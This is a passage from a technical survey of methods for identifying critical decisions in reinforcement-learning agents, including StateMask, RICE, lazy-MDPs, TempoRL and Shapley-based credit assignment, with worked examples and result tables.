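Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, avoid this problem by changing the agent's actions during training. They leave the original policy as it is and add a second agent, the mask network, whose only decision is whether to interfere. At each step, the policy proposes an action $a_t$ and the mask network outputs $m_t$, which is 0 or 1. The action that reaches the game is

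$$a_t' = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0,\\ \text{a random other action} & \text{if } m_t = 1.\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the mask network so that the agent earns the same return as before. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the original policy's expected return and $\eta(\pi_m)$ is its expected return with interference, the goal is to minimise

$$\left|\eta(\pi_m) - \eta(\pi)\right|.$$

After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask network leaves the action unchanged there. In Pong, the network can change actions while the ball flies towards the opponent, but it has to stop when the ball comes back.

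The mask network can meet this goal trivially by never interfering. The difference in return is then zero, and every state looks equally critical. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the network to randomise at least a certain share of steps. They implement this sparsity requirement as a bonus for interfering, with weight $w$.

The absolute value makes training awkward. An obvious method is to raise the return whenever it is below the original and lower it whenever it is above, but the return may then swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues prevent this by limiting each update so that

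$$\eta(\pi_m^{\text{old}}) \le \eta(\pi_m^{\text{new}}) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_m^{\text{old}}).$$

If the original return is 10 and the current one is 7, the next must lie between 7 and 13, so it can't be further from 10 than the current one is. The proof that this gap never grows applies to an idealised update, which the actual algorithm approximates. The measured gap shrank steadily in all ten games tested.

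Because the mask network randomises actions at many steps in the same run, it can detect groups of decisions that matter only together. One-step scores, such as the Q-value range, miss these groups. But when either of two decisions would be enough, the mask network's selection between them may be arbitrary. If a paddle can reach the ball by moving either early or late, the network could randomise the early steps and protect the late ones, or the reverse. Both masks preserve the return, so the objective does not determine which steps to label critical.

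### How well StateMask preserves the return

Across the ten games, interference changed the return by 5.17% on average. The change ranged from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in the Chinese card game DouDizhu.

These figures mean little without the share of steps that the network randomised, because a network that randomised none would score 0.00% in every game. Cheng and colleagues set the sparsity weight $w$ to zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole, which removed the bonus that discourages this trivial solution. They varied $w$ in Pong and in one of the games without the bonus, and found that a larger weight made the network randomise more often but hardly changed how well it ranked the steps.

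The steps that StateMask selects are often plausible. In a Connect Four game that the agent won, it highlighted the opening move in the centre column, which is known to be strong, and the last two moves. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it marked the early construction of buildings and units as critical and the final assault as unimportant. By then the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would have attacked without orders. A model trained to predict the outcome could have relied on those final steps, since they make the winner obvious.

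Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out, with critical steps chosen by four methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask when the agent played nearly perfectly and 59% chose it when the agent played less well. The researchers conclude that the method helps people understand the policy, but the survey measured which explanation participants preferred, not whether they could predict what the agent would do or find its faults. The participants were also an unusual audience, since 80% already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning.

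### The fidelity test

Cheng and colleagues gathered evidence about the agent itself with a test that Guo and colleagues had introduced with EDGE. The test starts with a recorded run and one method's ranking of the run's steps. The investigator takes the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the steps and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. The investigator then replays the recorded actions up to the start of that stretch, has the agent act randomly until the stretch ends, and lets the policy play the rest of the game.

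If $d$ is the resulting change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the length of the stretch and $L$ is the length of the run, the fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}.$$

A high score means that a short disturbance had a large effect. (Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign, so lower was better in their paper.)

StateMask had the highest score in all ten games and for all four percentages. The researchers compared it with EDGE, the state value $V(s)$ and the best-minus-mean gap, which they took from work on lazy-MDPs. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which they attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long runs. Beating the state value is less impressive because $V(s)$ measures how well the game is going rather than how much the next choice matters.

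The test favours StateMask because it measures the harm done by random actions, which is what StateMask learns to predict. None of the methods it was compared with learned from random actions, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare it with the rankings of Pouget and colleagues or McNamee and Chockler, which also rely on replacing actions. The high scores are good evidence that StateMask learned where random actions do harm, but they don't show that this is the right meaning of "critical".

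A competent policy seldom errs by acting at random, so random actions may not represent the mistakes it would make. StateMask's second agent is designed to make large changes while preserving the result, whereas the disturbance program of Ciftci and colleagues is designed to ruin the result with small changes.

The formula also has a weakness, because a method that scatters its top-ranked steps can score well without finding any that matter much. Suppose one method selects a stretch of 40 steps in a 200-step game, and randomising them changes the reward by 70% of the maximum. Its score is $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$. If another method selects a single step, and randomising it changes the reward by only 2% of the maximum, its score is higher, at $\ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.39$.

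The test also randomises only the longest stretch. If a game's result depends on an opening move and a reply 30 moves later, the test randomises at most one of them unless the method also ranks every step in between highly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several stretches at once.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Cheng and colleagues concede that StateMask may overlook important steps whose effects cancel out. For example, a run might contain one excellent move and one blunder. Randomising the excellent move lowers the expected return by 1, and randomising the blunder raises it by 1. If the mask network randomises both, the expected return stays the same, so both moves look unimportant. The bonus for randomising steps encourages this, because it is larger for two steps than for none.

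The problem is worse in a simplified version of the method. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, assume that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the policy's own choice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \le 0 \quad \text{for all } s.$$

Interference can then never raise the return above the original, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask network can simply maximise the return plus a small bonus $\alpha$ for each step it randomises:

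$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha m_t.$$

Any standard training algorithm can do this, and doing so took 16.8% less time on average than the original. Fidelity scores were about the same in the eight applications tested.

The assumption fails wherever the policy makes a mistake so bad that acting at random would be better. If a Pong paddle moves away from the ball, for example, the mask network gets a higher return by randomising that move, and so marks it as unimportant. The original objective discourages randomising a lone mistake like this, because doing so would push the return above the target.

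Cheng and colleagues had tested the simplified design a year earlier, in the supplement to *StateMask*, and found it less faithful for weaker agents in four games. In the board game Breakthrough, where the weaker agent came from halfway through training, interference changed the return by 28.57% with the simplified design and 12.89% with the original. They explain that the mask network had skipped the steps that caused the agent's defeats, so the agent played better. This is a serious drawback for RICE, whose purpose is to improve agents that have stopped short of the best play. RICE's favourable fidelity results come from other tasks, where the agents may have made fewer such mistakes.

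### Retraining from the critical steps

Another way to check the rankings is to use them for training. Cheng and colleagues replayed each recorded game up to its most critical stretch and let the agent practise from there to the end. With StateMask's rankings, the win rate of well-trained agents rose by 1.87 percentage points in Pong, 2.40 in Connect Four and 0.47 in DouDizhu. These gains were larger than with any other ranking but small in absolute terms, partly because the agents had little left to learn.

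Weaker agents improved much more:

| Game | EDGE | State value | Best minus mean | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +5.80 | +5.40 | +12.00 | +13.60 |
| Penalty shoot-out | +7.42 | +8.43 | +4.78 | +10.26 |
| Connect Four | +24.80 | +35.80 | +36.20 | +37.60 |
| Breakthrough | +68.40 | +65.80 | +68.80 | +69.00 |

In Breakthrough, the choice of ranking hardly mattered. The extra practice probably produced most of the gain, but without a comparison that started from random steps, we can't tell how much any of the rankings contributed.

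*RICE* includes that comparison and also changes the retraining, because practising only from critical states can make an agent do well from those states without doing well at the whole task. In one experiment, an agent learned to alter malicious files so that a detector would miss them. After practising only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of tests that began in such states but only 36.2% of ordinary tests. The same agent reached 38.8% in ordinary tests after further training without any ranking.

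RICE therefore starts some practice runs from critical states and others from the usual beginning, and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. With mixed starting points, the success rate in ordinary tests rose to 58.4%, and with the extra reward it reached 68.2%. The main experiments compared critical states with states chosen at random from the agent's own runs:

| Task | Before | Practice from random states | Practice from critical states |
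|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559.44 | 3,648.98 | 3,663.91 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,768.79 | 3,969.64 | 3,982.79 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.20% | 48.60% | 57.53% |

Random states produced 86% of the gain for Hopper and 94% for Walker2d, so the ranking added little there. This may be because a walking robot repeats the same movements, so it matters less where its practice begins. In the other four tasks, random states produced less than half of the gain, and in network defence they made the agent worse, so choosing critical states clearly helped.

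Retraining is an indirect test of an explanation. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a state can be critical even when the agent already takes the best action there, so practising from that state teaches it little. A ranking of critical states could therefore explain a policy accurately but be a poor guide to where the agent should practise.

### Training the mask together with the policy

StateMask can explain an agent in a game with several players, but it treats the other players as part of the environment. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives every agent its own mask network and lets the agents share lists of the states in which they randomised their actions. Each agent can then concentrate on states the others have not yet explored, which should avoid some duplicated effort.

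Their main formula for training the mask differs from StateMask's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\mathbb{E}[m_t] - 0.5\right)^2.$$

Here a high $m_t$ means that the agent keeps its own action. The formula only pushes the average output towards 0.5, so a network that outputs 0.5 in every state would satisfy it without identifying any critical steps. The information about which steps matter must therefore come from the algorithm's terms for preserving the reward and limiting changes in behaviour.

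MAGIC-MASK also updates the policies while the mask networks are learning, so the policies learn from runs in which some of their actions were random, and may adapt to that randomness. Its scores therefore describe policies that the explanation method helped shape, unlike StateMask's scores, which describe a policy that was already trained.

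## Training a policy to act only when it matters

Researchers can train a policy to make few decisions, rather than search a finished policy for its critical ones. They subtract a little reward each time the agent decides, so the agent does best by making its own choice only where that choice adds more reward than the penalty removes.

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lazy" action to a task, which lets a default policy choose what to do at that step. The default policy can be a random policy, a handwritten program or another trained network. Every action except the lazy one incurs a fixed penalty $c$. The modified task is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard training algorithms work on it unchanged.

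### The lazy gap

The agent's value in the modified task is its ordinary expected return minus the penalties it expects to pay:

$$V_+(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t u_t\right].$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the agent takes control at step $t$ and 0 if it defers, and $\pi$ is the combined behaviour of the agent and the default policy. An agent that takes control at every step of an endless task incurs a total discounted penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

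Let $Q_+(s,a)$ be the value of taking control with action $a$, after subtracting the present penalty and all later ones. If the agent defers and the default policy happens to pick the same action, the only difference is that the agent saves $c$. Deferring is therefore worth the default policy's average of $Q_+$, plus $c$. Jacq and colleagues call the difference between the best action and this average the lazy gap:

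$$G(s) = \max_a Q_+(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\left[Q_+(s,a)\right],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the default policy. The best strategy is to take control when $G(s) > c$ and defer otherwise. (One corollary in the paper prints this condition the wrong way round, but the proofs support the version given here.) With a uniformly random default, the lazy gap is the best-minus-mean score of Huang and colleagues, calculated from Q-values that include the penalties.

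Suppose an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the default policy chooses between the actions at random. In the first state, a fork in the path, the wrong turn causes a short delay. In the second, a ledge, the wrong step causes a fatal fall. The penalty is 1, and the action values in the table leave out any penalty for the current step.

| State | Action values | Lazy gap | Value of taking control | Value of deferring |
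|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 5.8 and 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Ledge | 6.0 and 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The agent defers at the fork and takes control on the ledge. With a penalty below 0.4 it would take control in both states, and with a penalty of 3 or more it would defer in both.

This assumes that the gaps stay the same as the penalty rises, but they can change because they include future penalties. If the ledge takes two correct steps to cross and the reward of 6 comes only at the end, the gap without a penalty is 3 at both steps. With a penalty of 2, an agent that has made the first step can expect only $6 - 2 = 4$, so the gap at the first step falls to 2 and the agent no longer takes control there, though it still does at the second step. On a ledge ten steps long, the agent stops controlling the first step at a penalty of about 0.55, although a fall there loses the same reward as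 a fall at the end. The penalty therefore makes early decisions look less critical when their benefit depends on many later controlled steps.

Jacq and colleagues also derive the range of useful penalties. The agent always defers if the penalty exceeds the largest lazy gap calculated from the default policy's own Q-values, and never defers if the penalty is below a certain minimum. That minimum depends partly on how much deferring lengthens the run, because a lazy step that adds one more controlled step later doesn't reduce the total penalty.

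### Where lazy agents took control

In the small Key-Door-Treasure maze, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and it earns a reward only at the end. With a random default policy and a low penalty for taking control, the best strategy was to take control in many squares. As Jacq and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control in fewer squares, until it did so only in the passages between rooms and near the treasure. In the same maze, the Q-value range mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure and didn't identify the important actions.

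The useful range of penalties can be narrow. When Jacq and colleagues added an apple worth a small reward to the maze, ordinary training led agents to settle for the apple. With a penalty of 0.03, the random default kept them exploring until they found the treasure, but with a penalty of 0.05, they never took control.

The Atari agents also used a random default. In Breakout, the agent took control shortly before the ball reached its paddle. In Bowling, it took control while preparing the throw and left control to the default once the ball was rolling, when its actions had no effect. Jacq and colleagues judged these moments by their own intuition and did not study how other viewers would judge them.

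They measured performance in six games where exploration is difficult, and compared the scores with those of a standard deep Q-network. Three of the results were:

| Game | Share of steps under the agent's control | Share of the standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Less than 10% | Almost 100% |
| Private Eye | 20% | More than 100% |
| Zaxxon | Less than 30% | 80% |

In Frostbite, agents trained with a low penalty scored twice as high as the standard network. Standard networks explore poorly in such games, so matching their scores may be a modest achievement. Each result is also an average of only three training runs.

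Even so, these shares are far lower than the 95% or more that Pouget and colleagues' pruned policies usually needed with a random default. The two experiments measured performance differently, but training probably explains part of the difference. A lazy agent can learn to steer towards situations where random actions do no harm, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward this. The lazy agent's small number of decisions therefore doesn't show that an ordinary agent's decisions are equally dispensable.

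The agent still uses estimated Q-values to decide when to take control, so this method has the same red-light problem as the scores calculated after training.

### What the default policy contributes

In another small task, the agent must cross three rivers by bridge. The reward is −100 for falling in and 1 for reaching the goal. Jacq and colleagues chose a default policy that was optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it acted at random. The lazy gap was positive only on the bridges, as it should be. But if the default had been optimal there too, the gap would have been zero everywhere and the agent would never have taken control, even though a wrong step on a bridge would still bring a reward of −100. The lazy gap measures how much the default policy needs correcting, not how dangerous a state is.

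Jacq and colleagues similarly say that the states where the agent takes control account for its improvement over the default. They argue that two defaults also show, more generally, whether a choice matters. If the agent defers even to a random default, the choice in that state is probably unimportant. The choice is probably important if the agent takes control from a default that usually acts optimally and only sometimes at random.

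The second default changes less than one might expect. If it acts optimally 90% of the time and uniformly at random otherwise, then for given Q-values each lazy gap is a tenth of what it would be with a fully random default. The ranking of states stays the same, and only those with the largest gaps still exceed the penalty. (The Q-values themselves may also change, because the default plays better later in the run.)

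A random default can also create problems that the agent then has to solve. In Breakout, for example, the default may move the paddle to the wrong side while the ball is away, so the agent must take control earlier to move it back. A viewer might take this for a critical moment in the game, when the agent is partly correcting the default's moves.

In another experiment, on 60 Atari games, Jacq and colleagues used networks trained to half of their final performance as defaults. With a penalty of 0.05, the new agents improved faster than networks trained from scratch, but their final median score was no higher. Such a default makes the agent harder to understand, because whenever the agent defers, another network chooses the action, and that network also needs to be explained.

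### Choosing how long to hold an action

Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, reduce the number of decisions without a default policy or a penalty. Their agent first chooses an action $a$ and then a number of steps $j$ for which to repeat it, up to a fixed maximum. It learns a separate value for each duration:

$$Q(s, j \mid a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^j Q^{\pi}(s_{t+j}, a_{t+j})\right].$$

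The sum is the reward collected while the agent holds the action, and the last term is the value of what follows. A ten-step hold contains every shorter hold within it, so it gives the agent 55 examples to learn from. These examples help it quickly learn which actions are worth repeating.

The reduction in decisions varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Ordinary agent | TempoRL agent |
|---|---|---|
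| Cliff (small grid) | 27.9 decisions | 5.2 decisions |
| Zigzag (small grid) | 83.6 decisions | 7.9 decisions |
| MountainCar | About three times as many as TempoRL | About 50 decisions |
| LunarLander | Every step | Nearly every step |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Every step | Roughly a third fewer |

The grid results exaggerate how many decisions a finished policy can skip. With a different schedule for random exploration during training, the ordinary agent's average on Cliff fell from 27.9 to 17.1, while TempoRL's barely changed. Much of the difference between the agents therefore seems to come from how fast they learned. In Ms. Pac-Man, both agents reached the same final score, so making fewer decisions there did not reduce the reward.

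Biedenkapp and colleagues suggest that the moments when the agent makes a new decision help explain its behaviour. On Cliff, these moments include the start, when the agent has cleared the cliff, and when it turns down to the goal. The agent also makes a decision on the way across, but only because it can't hold an action for more than seven steps. Similarly, once the MountainCar agent has enough speed, it keeps choosing the same push for the longest time allowed and has to decide again whenever that time runs out.

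The lack of a penalty for making decisions causes another problem. Late in training on Cliff, the number of decisions began to rise again. Biedenkapp and colleagues explain that several durations had reached the same value and their program broke ties at random. A new decision may therefore mean only that deciding again did not lower the expected return.

Jacq and colleagues object that TempoRL doesn't show where decisions have a strong effect, because the agent never gives up control. TempoRL shows when the agent may need to change its action, but a repeated action may be vital at every step, like holding a steering wheel through a bend. A lazy agent instead shows where its choice beats the default.

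### Other ways to charge for decisions

In some tasks, acting has a cost, such as fuel or a fee for trading shares. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) train one policy to choose actions and another to decide whether to carry them out or do nothing. The agent acts only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. They also describe a version with a fixed budget of actions, which avoids having to set an artificial cost. But because the budget caps the number of actions in advance, the number taken is a poor guide to how many the task requires.

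A penalty can also grow with the size of the departure from the default. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions are those of the next state under the agent's policy and under the default. If the default leads to four next states with equal probability, making one of them certain incurs a penalty of 1.39 times the penalty weight. Raising its probability to only 40%, with the rest divided equally, incurs about 0.05 times the weight. Because the penalty for small departures is so low, the agent can make them almost everywhere, which leaves no clear list of states where it took control.

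The penalty can also apply to deferring. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can answer a query itself or defer it to human experts who have a queue of work. The best rule is again a threshold, but the threshold depends on the length of the queue. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for deferring, the model should defer when its chance of being right is below 80%. If a longer queue raises the penalty for deferring to 5, the threshold drops to 50%. The model may therefore defer a query when the queue is short but answer the same query itself when the queue is long, so a record of deferrals reflects queue length as well as difficulty.

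### Adding waits to an existing policy

Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Let it Cook*, charge for every decision, including the decision to wait. Their agent can commit to doing nothing for a set number of steps, during which it doesn't even observe the game. In their version of Pong, it tries to score one point as quickly as possible within 1,000 steps, and can wait for up to 128 steps at a time:

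| Training method | Average steps played | Average decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 94.1 | 45.1 |
| Penalty of 1 | 94.2 | 26.5 |
| Penalty of 50 | 564.2 | 15.4 |
| Penalty of 100 | 1,000.0 | 8.2 |
| Reward first, then fewer decisions | 94.4 | 46.9 |

With a penalty of 100, the agent waits until time runs out without scoring. It makes about eight decisions, roughly the number needed to fill 1,000 steps with the longest possible waits, so these decisions identify no critical moments.

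The last row shows the method Watson and colleagues propose. It compares actions on expected reward first, and on the number of decisions only when the expected rewards are nearly equal, so no one has to set a penalty for deciding. In Pong, however, it made about 20 more decisions than the agent with a penalty of 1, which scored just as quickly. Even a policy trained to decide rarely can therefore make many avoidable decisions.

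A policy can also make fewer decisions and still perform worse. In a coffee-making task, an agent trained from scratch fetched sugar while the coffee brewed, and made 45.1 decisions in 45.5 steps. A slower, handwritten program did nothing during the brewing. When Watson and colleagues trained a second policy to insert waits into that program, the combination made 36 decisions but took 54 steps.

That second policy, called a wrapper, can also be added to a trained network. At each decision it either lets the network act or waits, and the network doesn't change. This partly answers the objection that training a policy to make few decisions explains a new policy instead of the one people wanted to understand. In Pong, a wrapped network needed only 30.5 decisions and still scored in 94.4 steps. But like a pruned policy, a wrapped network is not quite the same policy as the original.

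The results again depend on what the agent does between decisions. In MountainCar, even short waits made the agent slower, because waiting means applying no force. TempoRL cut the number of decisions in the same task by about two thirds, because its agent could keep applying force between them.

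## When a few decisions carry the outcome and when they do not

Pruned and lazy policies have chosen their own actions at anywhere from under a tenth of the steps to nearly all of them, depending on the task and on what replaced their choices at the other steps. An identity from reinforcement-learning theory helps explain this range by splitting the difference in return between two policies into one term per step. Whether a few decisions account for the outcome then depends on how those terms add up.

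### The performance-difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity while looking for a training method that improves a policy at every update. (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits a 1960 work by Howard.) Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ over a whole run. For any two policies with the same starting states,

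$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The return of $\pi'$ minus the return of $\pi$ equals the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions $\pi'$ takes, averaged over runs of $\pi'$. Each advantage is measured under $\pi$ and compares the action with $\pi$'s average behaviour in that state.

The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage equals, on average, its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the return of $\pi'$ and the value of the starting state under $\pi$ remain.

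Let $\pi$ be a trained policy and $\pi'$ a pruned version of it. Where the pruned policy keeps the original choice, the average advantage is zero, so all the loss comes from the steps with a default action. Each of these steps contributes its single-step loss, measured in the states that the pruned policy reaches. An investigator who scores decisions along the original policy's runs may be looking at different states. Kakade and Langford call a closely related problem a "measure mismatch", in which a policy may have almost nothing to gain in the states it usually visits even though large gains are available in states that only a better policy would reach.

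Even exact terms can give a false impression of sparsity. Imagine a lock with ten steps and two buttons. The right button leads to the next step, the wrong one ends the run, and the tenth correct press earns a reward of 1. A trained policy always succeeds, while a random one succeeds in one run out of 1,024, so the gap between them is 0.999. The identity accounts for this gap in two ways, depending on which policy supplies the values and which one plays:

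| Step | Random policy's values, trained policy plays | Trained policy's values, random policy plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.250 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| All ten | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last column omits the minus signs. In both columns, three steps account for 88% of the total, but they are the last three in one column and the first three in the other. An early correct press barely raises a random policy's expected return, because the policy will probably fail later anyway. Late wrong presses reduce its return only slightly on average, because it rarely gets that far. All ten presses are equally necessary, so finding most of the total advantage in a few decisions doesn't prove that the others are dispensable.

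### Many small losses

The few-decisions claim can also fail when every score is accurate and no decision affects another. Suppose a random action lowers the return by 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps in a run and by 20 at one other step. A ranking by single steps correctly puts that one step first, but the other steps together account for 100 of the 120 points that could be lost. A pruned policy that keeps only the top-ranked choice prevents a sixth of that loss, and preventing 90% of it requires keeping 881 of the 1,001 choices.

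Measurement error makes such a task look sparser than it is. If the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5, one run with the most important choice replaced and one without are usually enough to detect the loss of 20. Measuring a loss of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 20,000 runs of each kind. With fewer runs, investigators can't distinguish the small losses from zero and may treat them as zero.

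Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, allow for accumulation in their definition of a critical state. They call a state non-critical if it offers a large set of actions that each satisfy

$$\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s,a') - Q^{*}(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H},$$

where $H$ is the effective length of a run and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Dividing by $H$ ensures that a policy which takes such an action at every step loses at most $\varepsilon$ in total, as the identity confirms. For a run of 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 1, each action may lose only 0.001. A loss of 0.1 per step is a hundred times too large, even though it looks negligible beside a loss of 20.

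### Decisions that can replace each other

Suppose an agent passes two keys on its way to a locked door, and either key opens it. The trained policy picks up the first key. If an investigator makes it skip that key, it picks up the second and still succeeds. It also succeeds if it takes the first key and is made to skip the second. An importance score computed by changing one decision at a time is therefore zero for both keys, even though an agent that skips both fails.

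The identity still accounts for the loss. An agent that has skipped the first key reaches the second key without holding one, a state the trained policy never reaches on its own. Skipping the second key in that state loses the whole reward. The investigator's scores miss this importance because the scored runs never include that state.

The opposite case is a task with one key and one locked door, in which picking up the key and opening the door help only together. Replacing either action now loses the whole reward, so each receives a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2, although only 1 is at stake. An investigator who starts from the default policy and restores single choices gets the reverse result:

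| Task | Loss from replacing one choice | Loss from replacing both | Gain from restoring only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two keys is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key and door are both needed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pouget and colleagues' debugging method partly avoids both errors because it also replaces other choices at random in the same runs. At a mutation rate of 0.4, skipping one of two interchangeable keys lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points, since the agent skips the other key in 40% of runs. When the key and the door are both needed, replacing either choice lowers the chance by 60 points. But with ten interchangeable keys, skipping one matters only if the agent also skips the other nine, so the effect shrinks to about 0.03 points.

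### Ranking groups of states

McNamee and Chockler left combinations of decisions made at different times to later work. Levin and Chockler study these combinations by looking for states whose importance varies together. Their default action is again to repeat the previous one. Their method has four stages.

First, the method creates two collections of altered policies. Policies in the "plus" collection replace most choices with the default, and when one succeeds, the method records which states kept their original choice. These successful policies tend to have kept both choices in a pair that only works together. Policies in the "minus" collection keep most of the original choices, and when one fails, the method records which states had their choice replaced. These failed policies tend to have replaced both choices in a pair where either would have been enough.

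Second, the method turns each recorded set of states into a list of numbers, using a formula adapted from document search. Search engines often give a word more weight if it appears often in one document but rarely in others. Here the recorded sets play the part of documents and the states play the part of words. A state $s$ in set $D$ receives the weight

$$\frac{R(D)^2 - T}{\log_{\delta}\left(C(s) + \delta\right)}.$$

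$R(D)$ is the altered policy's reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $T$ is 0 in the plus collection and 1 in the minus collection, $C(s)$ is the number of recorded sets that contain the state, and $\delta$ controls how strongly the method discounts common states. Before that discount, a state gets 0.81 if its choice was kept in a policy with a reward of 0.9, and −0.99 if its choice was not kept in a policy with a reward of 0.1. States outside the set get 0.

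Third, principal component analysis finds the combinations of states whose weights vary most strongly together. The states with the largest coefficients in each combination, positive or negative, form a cluster. Finally, the method tests each cluster by keeping the original choices only in that cluster's states and using the default everywhere else. It ranks the clusters by the resulting average reward.

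Levin and Chockler compared three versions, which used the plus collection, the minus collection or both, with the debugging method and a ranking that puts the most frequently visited states first. In the Atari game Bowling, all three versions recovered most of the reward with far fewer states than the debugging method needed, but the frequency ranking needed even fewer. The minus version reached 80% of the reward using the original policy in a smaller share of steps than the frequency ranking did, but it needed a larger share to reach 95%.

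The clearest success was Krull, another Atari game, where the plus version outperformed every other ranking by share of steps. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has states that are neither especially common nor important individually but matter as a group. However, these two games suited the method best. In many others it beat only one of the two main alternatives, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods on each task.

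The clusters also need careful reading because a recorded set contains only states that the agent visited. Two states on the same route may therefore appear together simply because the agent passes through both. The final ranking tests clusters one at a time, so two clusters that help only when combined will both rank low.

### Shapley values for decisions

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result among players who depend on each other, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply it to the actions of a single run. Let $f(Z)$ be the return lost when a set of actions $Z$ gives way to default actions. The credit of the action at step $t$, in a run of $T$ steps, is

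$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\left[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\right].$$

The formula is equivalent to replacing the actions one at a time in a random order and recording how much the return falls when action $t$ is replaced. The action's credit is the average fall over all orders. With two interchangeable keys, the return falls only when the agent loses the second key. Each key is second in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5. In the ten-step lock, each press gets a tenth of the gap, which corrects the imbalance in the earlier table.

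The credits always add up to the total difference between the recorded run and a run with default actions throughout. An action that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. But the key and the door that are both needed get 0.5 each, just like the interchangeable keys. A person checking the policy would want to know whether the agent can still succeed without one of the two decisions, and the credits don't show this.

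Two earlier papers use Shapley values in reinforcement learning to divide credit among the features of a state, such as an agent's coordinates, rather than to identify which decisions in a run mattered. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) finds that applying this method to a value function does not explain the agent's performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines a version that does divide up expected return among the features of a single state.

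Li and colleagues also try to separate skill from luck. When they replay a run with some actions changed, they reuse its recorded random events until the replay diverges from the original, then draw new ones. In one test task, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the final action determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Their method gives the final action no credit on the coin-flip branch, even if the agent won.

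The main drawback is the amount of computation. Calculating exact credits requires testing every combination of replaced actions, which is 8,192 for 13 steps and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Li and colleagues instead sample combinations and use each replay to update the credits of all the actions, so the work grows with the number of steps times the number of samples. The method also requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. When success depends on a long unbroken sequence, as in the lock, nearly every sampled combination breaks the sequence, and the estimates become noisy.

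The evidence for these credit estimates comes mostly from using them to train agents. In a noisy 100-step task where only the first action affected the final reward, agents trained with the credits always learned the right action. Of two standard methods, REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of cases and PPO in about 5%. This suggests that the credits can identify a single critical decision. However, Li and colleagues used small artificial tasks and left Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

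### Tasks with few critical decisions

The claim that a few decisions determine the outcome is most plausible for tasks with bottlenecks. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a wide space in many directions but must steer precisely through a narrow doorway. Similarly, a robot can approach an object in many ways and usually undo a poor movement, but it must be careful when grasping the object. Ciftci and colleagues found this pattern when a robot stacked cubes. Their measure peaked as the gripper lined up with a cube and again as it lined the cube up for placement, while the robot could often recover from errors of similar size during the earlier reach.

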